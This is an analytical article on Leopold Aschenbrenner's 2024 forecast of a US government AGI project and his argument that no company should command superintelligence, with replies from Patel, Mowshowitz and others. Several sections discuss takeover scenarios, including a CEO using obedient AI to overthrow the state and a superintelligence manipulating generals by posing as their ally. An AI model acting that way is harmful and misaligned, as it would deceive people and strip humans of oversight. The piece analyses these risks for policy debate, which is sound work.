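# The 2024 Insider Forecast of a Government AGI Project and Its Claim That No Company Should Hold Superintelligence

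## What was the 2024 forecast of a government AGI project, and who made it?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States government would take charge of building the most advanced artificial intelligence by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner, then 22, had worked until that April at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He called the government effort The Project, a name that recalls the Manhattan Project, and argued that no start-up or chief executive should control what it produced, because he expected the technology to become the most powerful weapon in existence.

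Aschenbrenner used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, and with it nearly every job that a person can do remotely, though he allowed that robotics might take longer. The term has no agreed definition, and he complained that many people now use it for little more than a very good chatbot. Superintelligence means AI systems much smarter than humans. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the route from AGI to superintelligence as an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than its designers could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. This is why Aschenbrenner likened the theft of a superintelligence's weights to getting a direct copy of the atomic bomb.

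### Aschenbrenner's career and dismissal

Much of what the public knows about Aschenbrenner's career comes from *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview of about four and a half hours that Dwarkesh Patel published on the day Aschenbrenner released the essays. Patel introduced him as a friend and had once received a small grant from a foundation where Aschenbrenner worked, so the biographical parts are friendly. But Patel disagreed with him for most of their argument about government control.

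Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and entered Columbia University at fifteen. He graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He studied mathematics, statistics and economics, and at seventeen he wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk that impressed the economist Tyler Cowen. After some research at Oxford he joined the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Its team of four expected to give away billions of dollars. The foundation collapsed in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light. Aschenbrenner told Patel that this taught him to pay attention to the character of successful chief executives, whose behaviour he and others had tended to excuse.

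He then joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike. The team's task was to find a way to control AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Aschenbrenner expected it to fail once a model could produce, say, a million lines of code that no rater could follow. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to long-term safety research, a promise that helped it recruit, but he said the company did not keep it. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and the team dissolved. Fortune (2024) reported that within weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new safety committee that he would lead.

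By then Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI. In April The Decoder reported that OpenAI had fired two safety researchers for alleged leaks, though The Decoder could not establish what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He told Patel that when he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

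He believed that an earlier dispute had mattered more. In 2023 he had written a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign espionage egregiously insufficient, and after a security incident he gave it to members of the board. OpenAI formally warned him for doing so. He said the company later told him that this warning was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. Transformer's article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* repeated his account that a lawyer had asked him, among other things, whether the government should be involved in AGI. Aschenbrenner also told Patel that OpenAI cited his conversations with outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project.

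An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider, as NDTV reported, that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal. The spokesperson also said the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work, but did not specify which ones in the quoted remarks. The detailed sequence of events therefore comes from Aschenbrenner's own account, and the reason for his dismissal remains in dispute. He left without signing the agreement that OpenAI attached to his equity, which he valued at close to a million dollars, and so remained free to criticize the company.

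### The essays and the fund

The series came out on 4 June 2024, according to Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). It has an introduction and five numbered chapters, and is 165 pages long as a single file. Aschenbrenner wrote that he had drawn only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. He dedicated the series to Sutskever.

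He launched an investment firm at the same time. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, made anchor investments, as did the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Aschenbrenner described the firm to Patel as a "brain trust" on AI that would bet on AGI and superintelligence arriving before the end of the decade, and he conceded that it would do badly if that was wrong. A friend had joked that the firm was a perfect hedge for him because, if AGI came, his skills would lose their value but his capital would grow.

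On 23 June, Axios published *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, which listed ten takeaways, called the work a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, and warned that an AI investor is not a disinterested party. It added that most experts in the industry disagreed with him and did not expect today's language models to develop into AGI. In August, Kannegieter wrote in Lawfare, a security and law site, that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's financial interest is a fair reason to check his dates. It is less clearly a reason to doubt his forecast of The Project, since a state takeover could hurt investors in AI companies, and he listed nationalization among the events that his firm would have to time correctly.

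### From faster computers to a government project

Each step of the forecast depends on the one before it. In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner starts with the progress from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). He compares the first to a preschooler and the second to a smart high-school student, while admitting that such comparisons are flawed. He then measures the inputs to this progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computation, added about as much again. Together, the two had increased "effective compute" by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

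He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, a factor of 100,000. The two yearly rates alone would give only 4. The fifth depends on investment growing faster than the trend, towards a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he thought plausible, or on algorithms improving faster than before. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step, operating a computer or working on one problem for weeks. He thought a second jump of the same size would take models from the level of a high-school student to something like an expert colleague, which made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

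He acknowledged that progress could stall, since developers had already trained models on much of the usable internet and would need ways for models to learn more from the same data. He was confident they would succeed because of the optimism of people in the industry and an analogy with human study, in which a student works through a textbook slowly instead of skimming it. The New Atlantis found his reasoning straightforward and largely persuasive, but objected that he had followed computer scientists in reducing general intelligence to success on things like examinations and programming problems.

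In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he argued that AGI would soon improve itself, because AI researchers do all their work on computers. He estimated that by 2027 the industry would own enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory when he wrote. These automated researchers might make a decade of algorithmic progress, another 5 orders of magnitude, in a year.

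Aschenbrenner, who trained in economics, considered the objection that ideas get harder to find, so extra researchers would only keep progress going at its old pace. He argued that the answer depends on whether each tenfold improvement makes the next one more or less than ten times as hard. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms improve a hundredfold in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold over such a period, and certainly less than a hundredfold. If algorithms a hundred times as efficient let the same chips run a hundred times as many automated researchers, and the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times the effort, each gain provides more than enough researchers to achieve the next, and progress accelerates.

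Aschenbrenner called this napkin arithmetic. It credits the whole improvement to the growth in staff, although the laboratories' computing power also grew enormously in those years and researchers need it to test their ideas. He considered the shortage of computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck, so he assumed that a roughly million-fold increase in effort would speed research up only about tenfold. His friend James Bradbury made a related objection, that thousands of academics already study machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, apparently because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answered that academics often work on the wrong things and don't know what the laboratories know. He also described a slower path, in which AI systems would first make research about 1.5 times as fast, then three times, and ten times only in 2028 or 2029. On either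 path he expected superintelligence by about the end of the decade.

He expected superintelligent systems to do a century's worth of research and development in less than ten years, across all of science, not only computing. At that rate, a country two years ahead of its rival would have a lead worth about twenty years of ordinary technological progress. He credited the Western coalition with a similar lead in the 1991 Gulf War, when by his figures it destroyed its opponents at a ratio of 100 to one. He imagined swarms of tiny drones finding submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and hacking that could disable an enemy's forces. He thought whoever controlled such systems could probably also overthrow the US government.

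The last step is political and can't be forecast from trend lines, so Aschenbrenner relies on two precedents in *IV. The Project*. In February 2020 American officials were still dismissing the coronavirus, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of a year's national income. The atomic bomb took longer. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the government gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his experiments, and a full programme began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected the government's response to AI to be late and clumsy too, then very fast once officials saw a frightening demonstration or discovered that China had infiltrated the laboratories. He expected officials to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

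He put the start of The Project at 2027/28, the intelligence explosion at 2028/29 and superintelligence at 2030. Officials would thus have to act on their expectations of AI that did not yet exist. He was more confident that the government would get involved than about when it would. The essay leaves open whether Washington would recognize what was coming a couple of years before the intelligence explosion or only in the middle of it, and he told Patel that he expected the government to be "kind of too late".

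### What The Project could look like

Aschenbrenner thought the government might nationalize the AI laboratories outright, with the state owning them and the military employing their staff, but he expected a smoother arrangement. It might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to government order, or it might be a joint venture between the laboratories, the large cloud-computing companies and the government. He also thought the laboratories might "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), in the way they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would have to supply trillions of dollars, and he suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials.

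In the interview, Aschenbrenner preferred to compare the project to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 American programme that sped up Covid vaccines by promising drug companies large purchases in advance. Patel replied that Warp Speed had worked because private companies led it. He also doubted that rival laboratories, each with its own methods and code, would move faster after a merger. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google, which had merged two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, with some disruption but no lasting harm. He agreed that companies would play the leading role.

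Although these models are loose, he expected major changes under any of them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, submit to severe vetting and constant monitoring, and lose some of their freedom to leave their jobs. The government would keep the military uses, and companies would sell civilian products once the danger had passed, as Boeing had used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He also wanted a close alliance of democracies to build superintelligence together and share its peaceful benefits with a wider group of countries that agreed not to build their own.

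Aschenbrenner also spoke less carefully than he wrote. He told Patel that ideally "you nationalize early enough to lock stuff down", although he had written that a contract or a joint venture would do. Patel could accept companies clearing each large training run with the president's national security adviser, but worried about a project directly inside the military. By the end, Aschenbrenner said they disagreed about the form of government involvement, which he said would look more like the national security state than a start-up.

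In the chapter's first footnote, he compared the looser arrangements with the production of American nuclear weapons. Private companies help make the components, but the government never lets them possess a finished weapon. By that standard, he wrote, the version of The Project he had in mind was "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

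## Why did the essay say no company should command superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner also compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons when he asked who should control it. In *The Project* he wrote that it "should not be under the unilateral command of a random CEO", and that only the government could provide a sane chain of command, with settled rules about who may decide to use a weapon and who can overrule that decision. He had other reasons for wanting the government involved, including espionage, safety and the rivalry with China, but this argument is about legitimacy and would apply even to a company with perfect security and careful engineers.

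He never set the argument out in steps. Its parts lie scattered through a few paragraphs, some footnotes and the interview with Patel, and together they come to five premises:

1. Superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in the world.
2. If private companies develop it, between one and three of them will have it.
3. The chief executive of such a company could overthrow the US government, and would not need the staff's help, because AI systems would be doing most of their work.
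4. Democratic societies have decided that elected governments control the military.
5. The institutions that restrain the American government have lasted for more than two hundred years, while the special arrangements for governing AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the private route was the radical one, because it meant "taking a bet on private AI CEOs wielding military power".

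If superintelligence is a weapon and elected governments control weapons, then the government should control its military use, even if no chief executive could ever stage a coup. Ordinary law might be too weak because a company that could overthrow the government could also ignore its courts. Aschenbrenner compares track records to answer people who trust the government no more than they trust the companies.

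### The nuclear comparison

Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine that the United States had developed the atomic bomb by letting Uber improvise, or that Elon Musk had final command of the nuclear arsenal. In a footnote he recalled Altman's remark that everybody gains ten "crazy points" with each year that AGI gets closer. He told Patel that the country doesn't control nuclear weapons by strengthening the Second Amendment right to bear arms until every state has its own arsenal.

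Few people would want Musk to command the American arsenal, so the argument depends on how closely superintelligence resembles an arsenal. Aschenbrenner accepted that superintelligence would have civilian uses, but nuclear technology had them too, and private companies built a large nuclear power industry in the 1960s and 1970s while the government kept the weapons. He considered superintelligence closer to nuclear weapons than to the internet because he expected it to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s.

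Patel objected that nuclear power came about a decade after the bomb, whereas a general AI system would have all its uses at once. He compared AGI to the sudden arrival of 100 million people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought nobody would talk about nationalizing them, although he would worry if one power got them all. Aschenbrenner replied that people do worry about something similar, the rise of China, whose billion people can do a great deal of industry and technology. He said superintelligence would be like that rise multiplied by a hundred in a very short time. Both men feared concentration of the technology, but they disagreed about whether it would happen by itself.

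Patel returned to the comparison in March 2026 in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He called AI the substrate of future civilization and likened it to industrialization, which no single owner could control the way a state controls a bomb. If he is right, a government that took control of AI as a weapon would also control commerce and information.

Aschenbrenner's worry is also stronger because a chief executive who wanted to rule would get more from a superintelligent system than from an arsenal. Bombs are a poor tool for seizing power. The American military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country, as he pointed out, but officers would have to go along with it, and the ruler would have nobody left to govern. A superintelligent system could in principle also plan, persuade, watch people and run an administration.

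The nuclear precedent is weakest on how the state would get control, because Washington paid for the atomic bomb and owned it from the start, so it never had to take the bomb from a company. In March 2026 Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried to fill this gap with a hypothetical. Gruber (2026) quoted him as arguing that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy that company. Thompson was writing about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to lift restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

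Thompson started from the view that international law comes down to power, or "might makes right". His argument gives a reason to expect a state to crush such a company, but doesn't show that the state would be entitled to do so. Aschenbrenner needed the stronger claim because he was defending courts, constitutions and elected officials, which matter only if some uses of power are legitimate and others are not. Patel replied to both men that neither private companies nor the Pentagon are ideal stewards of superintelligence, and he thought nobody was qualified.

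Humanity has survived for about eighty years since a government built the atomic bomb. An article published by the investment firm a16z cautioned that this is only one case, and doesn't mean a government project to build AI would turn out as well.

### The biggest guns and the Landfrieden

In another footnote, Aschenbrenner called it "an enormous civilizational achievement" that the government has the biggest guns, because people can now settle their disputes in court. In the interview, he gave the example of the Landfrieden, the public peace of the Holy Roman Empire in central Europe. He told Patel that under it, if someone from a neighbouring town committed a crime, the injured side took the case to an imperial court instead of fighting a battle. He said that leaving superintelligence to private companies would overturn a 500-year-old achievement. The date fits the Perpetual Peace of 1495,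 when the emperor Maximilian I and the imperial assembly outlawed private feuds and set up a central court.

The history supports Aschenbrenner's argument less well than he implied. The emperor did not have the strongest forces. Princes and the larger cities kept their own troops, and the court depended on them to enforce its judgments, so the Landfrieden put armed rivals under a common law without disarming them. This is closer to the arrangement Patel wanted, in which several companies compete under government rules. But the peace failed when powerful princes chose war, most disastrously in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. A defender of Aschenbrenner could fairly say that this happens when courts have no force of their own.

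The principle that private parties may not wage war does not depend on the medieval example. When Patel suggested that the companies might clear their training runs with the White House, Aschenbrenner asked whether Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would launch a Stuxnet attack on China's data centres, referring to the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Patel never said that Amodei should, and changed the subject to Microsoft, whose engineers could already look for secret flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer if their chief executive, Satya Nadella, told them to. Aschenbrenner said the government would shut them down and that they could not carry out a coup, and Patel agreed.

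The premise that elected governments control the military is sound, but it covers only military uses. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing, which may sell stealth fighters only to the government but airliners to anyone, works because a fighter and an airliner are separate machines. The same AI model might design both vaccines and pathogens, so any company or government that held it would have both the weapon and the source of the civilian work.

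### Burke and the OpenAI board crisis

Aschenbrenner called his case for state institutions "simply a Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer. Burke trusted inherited institutions more than new designs, because long experience had exposed faults in them that no planner could have foreseen. Aschenbrenner meant the constitution, the courts, and habits such as generals refusing illegal orders. He wrote that these have restrained a government that could have seized total power at any time.

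Patel answered that the balance between private and public power had also held for hundreds of years, so a follower of Burke should hesitate before putting the world's most important industry under government control. Aschenbrenner said that the balance had held because the government had the biggest guns, and that no chief executive or nonprofit board had ever been able to launch nuclear weapons. Patel also doubted that the state's record was as good as it looked. American institutions had nearly broken several times, he said, and most countries had at some point lost their wealth to war or revolution. He compared the argument to saying that nuclear war must be unlikely because it has not happened in eighty years, when he thought people had worked hard to prevent it.

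The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, rejected both appeals to history. He accepted that free private enterprise had mostly given the best results, but only while humans were the most capable agents. Superintelligence would invalidate the record of constitutions for the same reason. Whether the government's checks would survive is a separate problem, but Aschenbrenner's argument requires them at least to hold up better than a company's. Aschenbrenner gave one example for the company's side of that comparison.

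In 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, an unusual arrangement meant to let the directors put the organization's mission ahead of profit, if necessary by removing the chief executive. That November the directors dismissed Altman. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and within days Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. When Aschenbrenner and Patel spoke the following spring, Altman also had a seat on the board.

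Aschenbrenner refused to sign the letter despite what he described as pressure to do so. He told Patel that by the Monday, when the letter was circulating, the board should probably have resigned because it had lost the staff's trust. But he said he objected to the letter because it didn't ask for an independent board to replace the existing one. He thought the staff had exercised their power as a kind of direct democracy, and that the episode showed the value of representative bodies that deliberate before they act.

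Mowshowitz pointed out that the same events support the opposite reading. They could be seen as a popular demagogue overthrowing the rightful parliament by threatening to tear the whole place down, then suppressing dissent, or as a democratic vote in which the voters were fooled. He thought it mattered more that skilled people had threatened to take their work elsewhere, because this showed how hard it is to get good research out of people who don't want a project to succeed.

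All these readings agree that the directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument. The warning he says he received for taking his security memo to the board also supports it. Patel found the warning odd, since the board's job was to make sure that OpenAI was following its mission and it needed such information to do so.

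Still, this is a single case from a company with unusual rules. The crisis was a dispute over who should run OpenAI, and nobody in it was trying to use AI against the state. The board's failure to remove the chief executive also does not show that outside checks such as courts, police and regulators would fail, because the crisis did not test them.

The outcome also depended on the influence of laboratory staff, which Aschenbrenner expected to disappear. He told Patel that staff had enormous influence, as the November events had shown, but would lose it once AI systems could do their jobs. After that, he said, a few people would be in charge of armies of automated AIs. In 2023 the staff used their influence to bring Altman back, not to restrain him, but employees who can bring a chief executive back by threatening to leave could use the same threat to stop one. If AI systems did the work,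 a threat to resign would mean little. Whoever could give the systems instructions would have control, and a board with the legal right to dismiss the chief executive would also need some way to lock the chief executive out of the systems.

Automation supports the premise that a chief executive could stage a coup. Usurpers have needed soldiers and clerks, who can refuse orders, and AI systems that obey their owner would remove that obstacle. Aschenbrenner also worried about the period before automation is complete. He wrote that unvetted employees could misuse a laboratory's systems unnoticed, because the laboratories had almost no internal controls.

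### Patel's replies about fertilizer and markets

Patel thought society could count on cooperation and market incentives to keep a balance of power, without relying on chief executives being good people. He pointed out that a manufacturer of industrial fertilizer, which can be made into explosives, could have blown up ancient Rome and could probably blow up Washington today. Private companies also control vital resources such as the water supply. The people who run these businesses rarely use their capacity for harm. Patel expected AGI to spread through the economy as the benefits of industrialization had, so that McDonald's, JP Morgan and some unknown start-up would all have AGI workers and become more effective.

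Aschenbrenner replied that a fertilizer manufacturer can't overthrow the US government, but an AI company with superintelligence quite plausibly could. He also thought the change would be faster, as if the world went from bayonets and horses to tanks and fighter jets within a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a few years after that. An attacker might release a thousand synthetic viruses before anyone had a defence against them.

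Patel's example gives a good reason for Aschenbrenner's worry. The modern manufacturer is harmless to the state because the state has modern weapons too, but he might well be able to rule ancient Rome if he took his factory there. The danger depends on how far ahead of everyone else he is, and Patel's hope for a balance of power assumes that no company gets far ahead.

Aschenbrenner expected that few would even be close, because of cost and secrecy. He thought the computing clusters needed to reach superintelligence would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and he told Patel that a $100 billion computer would not fall in price to $1,000 in his lifetime. The laboratories had also largely stopped publishing their methods. In *The Project* he therefore predicted two or three leading players, with openly available models a couple of years behind.

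He also argued, in his case about espionage, that without government protection the technology would spread to dozens of hostile states. If so, a company would not keep its monopoly for long. Both claims could still be true, because a copy in Beijing or Pyongyang would not protect the US government from an American chief executive. But together they don't fit a simple picture in which one person holds power over the whole world.

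### One firm six months ahead

In the interview, Aschenbrenner gave the example of OpenAI having a six-month lead. The size of such a lead depends on when it occurs. At the 2024 pace, six months of progress multiplies effective compute by about three, which is not enough for anyone to overthrow a state. At the pace he expected during the intelligence explosion, six months would multiply it by about 300 if progress were steady. That is roughly half the orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the company would be starting from systems that already matched human researchers.

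The coup premise is strongest for a company that reaches superintelligence first and keeps it. Mowshowitz thought such a company would effectively become the government, whether or not other companies might have balanced its power later. He also noted that it would have a motive to hide. It could use its AI only for research, and sell nothing that attracted attention, until it was too late for anyone to respond. Patel conceded much of this. If Altman or Amodei had a one-year lead, he would worry about leaving superintelligence in private hands, but he would worry just as much about giving it to the president.

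Even so, a chief executive could seize power only if several conditions held. The systems would have to obey the executive personally. Systems that nobody could control would pose a different danger. Colleagues, directors and the company that owned the data centre would all have to be unable to cut off access, and the government would have to be slow to respond.

Aschenbrenner himself gave a reason to doubt that the last condition would be met easily. In discussing China with Patel, he described a period of "insane vulnerability" after the intelligence explosion and before the mass production of robots, when the superintelligence would exist only on a cluster of computers. Patel had said that data centres are visible from space, stay in one place and can be destroyed with a cruise missile. The American government could reach an American company's data centre even more easily, by sending the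 FBI. A chief executive would have to win without an army, by hacking or persuasion, before officials understood what was happening.

Aschenbrenner thought whoever controlled superintelligence might be able to defeat a state. He cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire, in which a few hundred men defeated a state of several million people through cunning and some technological advantage, with some help from disease. He imagined a superintelligence manipulating the opposing generals by pretending to be their ally. The conquest shows that a small force can sometimes defeat a large state, but not how often, so the essay's "quite plausible" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

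### Three firms level

Suppose instead that three companies reach superintelligence together. A chief executive who tried to overthrow the government would face two rivals with equally capable systems and strong reasons to help the government. This is the balance of power that Patel had in mind, and it makes a coup by one person look unlikely. A coup could still happen if two of the companies joined forces or if one pulled ahead, which would be easy during an intelligence explosion, when a delay of weeks might matter as much as a delay of a year does now.

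Aschenbrenner mainly thought such a situation would be intolerable for other reasons. He imagined Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each determined not to let the other win, and both building what amounted to private arsenals and robot armies. He thought the government would never permit it. The Landfrieden comparison also fits best here, since the companies would be like the feuding towns, but courts and rules ended those feuds without merging the towns. The legitimacy argument gives the government good reason to forbid private arsenals and to prevent any of the three companies from winning outright. It gives much less reason for the merger Aschenbrenner expected, which would leave one holder of superintelligence instead of three and remove the rivals who might have resisted a usurper.

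### Slow progress with wide access

The premise that a company could stage a coup fails if progress takes many years and thousands of organizations have similar systems. The government would have such systems too, and a company would find it hard to become much more powerful than everyone else. Patel said he firmly favoured private ownership in that scenario. He added that nationalization is hard to reverse, and asked why the country should not wait until it knew which scenario it was in.

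Aschenbrenner didn't really disagree. He wrote that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly, and he told Patel that progress could stagnate. He supported the companies' scaling policies, their promises to take precautions when models reach certain levels of ability, partly because they would help show whether progress was stagnating. He said the government would not nationalize anything while it was unclear what was happening. By the end of their argument, Patel said he was "somewhat on the way there" if the intelligence explosion looked as Aschenbrenner described it.

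Wide access is also dangerous. Many people could try to make biological weapons, and Mowshowitz feared that competition would push people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems until humans had lost control altogether. These dangers may be good reasons for strict laws, but they do not depend on any company being able to seize the government, so they are separate from the argument that companies should not command superintelligence.

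The coup premise holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Progress must be very fast, one company must be ahead when progress speeds up, and the government must have no comparable systems and no early warning. Aschenbrenner considered those conditions likely. A reader who doubts the intelligence explosion need not accept the premise, but the simpler principle that companies may not wage war would still apply.

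### If AGI had arrived in 2005

In the interview, Patel asked whether Aschenbrenner would still want a national project if China were not a competitor and countries such as Iran and North Korea were far behind. Aschenbrenner first said that Russia and others would still try to steal the technology and make weapons with it. But he thought there would have been more room for a smaller government role if AGI had emerged in 2005, when no other country came near the United States in power. He called that a unique moment, since at almost any other time in history there would have been a rival great power.

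The concession is hard to reconcile with the legitimacy argument. A chief executive's ability to overthrow the American government doesn't depend on China. Superintelligence in 2005 would have been just as powerful, and the company's staff just as replaceable. If no private person should command such a weapon, that would have applied in 2005 too. A coup might even have been easier without foreign rivals, since officials would have had less reason to watch the laboratories.

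Aschenbrenner could reply that without a race, there would have been time for companies to pause and for Congress to pass laws at its usual speed. That would make slower, more open control possible, and he did say "less" involvement rather than none. But a pause in the race with China would not by itself stop an American company from moving ahead in secret.

The concession makes more sense if the legitimacy argument was never meant to justify the whole project. The foreign threat is the reason for merging the laboratories, moving researchers to a secure site and quickly spending trillions of dollars. In *The Project* Aschenbrenner wrote that security "alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project", and he never said the same about the chain of command. The principle that no company should command superintelligence would have required some government action in 2005, but probably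 much less than he predicted for 2027 or 2028.

### Ownership, command or a veto

The premises don't require state ownership, which would be the most drastic way to apply the principle. Lockheed Martin belongs to its shareholders, but it doesn't decide which countries its aircraft bomb. Aschenbrenner accepted that state ownership wasn't necessary when he said he expected contracts or a joint venture. He objected to "unilateral command", which leaves room for a private company to make superintelligence under someone else's authority.

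State command would be enough only if the government really controlled the system. Once an air force takes delivery of an aircraft, the manufacturer can no longer fly it, but an AI company might keep the model weights, run the model on its own computers and change its behaviour with an update. Under such a contract, the president could be nominally in charge while the company's engineers decided what the system did. The American rule against private possession of a finished nuclear weapon avoids this problem. The equivalent for AI would be public custody of the finished weights, or at least a way for officials to shut the system down without the company's help. Aschenbrenner specified neither, and he admitted that hardly anyone had worked out what a sane chain of command would look like.

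A veto is the mildest of the options, and it was close to Patel's idea of competing companies that clear their large training runs with the White House. It would be reasonable if three firms were level, and perhaps more than enough if progress were slow. If a single firm were far ahead, a veto over use might be worthless, since a chief executive ready to overthrow the government would be unlikely to obey it. The government would have to know about the training run and act while it could still stop it. So the coup premise, if one believes it, is an argument for inspecting the laboratories before superintelligence exists. The government takeover that Aschenbrenner forecast would be chaotic and late, possibly too late to help.

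A company may want a veto too. In 2026 Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon over uses of its AI that the company would not permit, and the investor Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now opposed to it. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who had for years called for more government oversight, denied that opposing the Pentagon made him a hypocrite. He had a point, because a government can forbid a company to build something dangerous without having the right to make it supply whatever the military asks for. Refusing to sell a product for surveillance is also different from deciding whom to attack.

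The difference between refusing to supply a system and commanding it shrinks when there is only one supplier. If three companies have equally good systems and one refuses, the government can go to the others. If a single company had the only superintelligence, and the country could not defend itself without it, that company's refusal would decide national policy. Aschenbrenner's objection to private command would then apply even to a chief executive who only refused to supply the system.

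## Did other former lab staff reach the same conclusion?

Other former staff of the leading AI companies agreed with Aschenbrenner that the companies could not be left to govern themselves, but they wanted different remedies. Most asked for outside rules and more openness, and would have kept the technology in private hands. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI later in 2024, came closest to The Project by proposing a single merged effort, but he wanted many countries to run it.

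### Why they distrusted the companies

On 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner published his essays, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies released an open letter. Seven gave their names, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI. Aschenbrenner was not one of the seven. The other six were anonymous, and four still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They gave no example, but the OpenAI board's failure to remove Altman is the obvious one. They also complained that the companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the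 public.

Saunders gave the Senate more detail that September. He had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and resigned in February 2024, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists him as a witness alongside Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said AGI was plausible in as little as three years, which is close to Aschenbrenner's forecast. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He had left because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible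 decisions about AGI".

This testimony supports the security complaint that Aschenbrenner says he made in his 2023 memo. But the witnesses were not independent of one another. Eleven of the thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and Saunders described the Superalignment team's work from the inside. People who resign in protest are also more likely to speak out than people who are content. The witnesses' agreement is good evidence about OpenAI and weaker evidence about Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although Saunders argued that the whole industry had the same incentive to put speed first.

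### Rules for companies that stay private

The signers asked the companies for four commitments. The companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or use a departing employee's equity to punish it. They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization. They would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. And they would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

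These commitments would have covered two of Aschenbrenner's grievances, the loss of his equity and the warning over his memo to the board. They might not have covered the document he sent to outside researchers, because the signers accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

Under these commitments the companies would still have had the final say. The signers presented whistleblowing as a stopgap, needed "so long as there is no effective government oversight". Saunders asked Congress to provide that oversight. He wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory third-party testing of AI systems before and after release, and an independent oversight body like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. A month earlier, he and Kokotajlo had told the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, in a letter that OpenAI's complaints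 about it "do not seem in good faith", Fortune reported. Kokotajlo told the magazine that OpenAI's opposition in some sense betrayed the plan he and his colleagues had in 2022. California's governor vetoed the bill that September.

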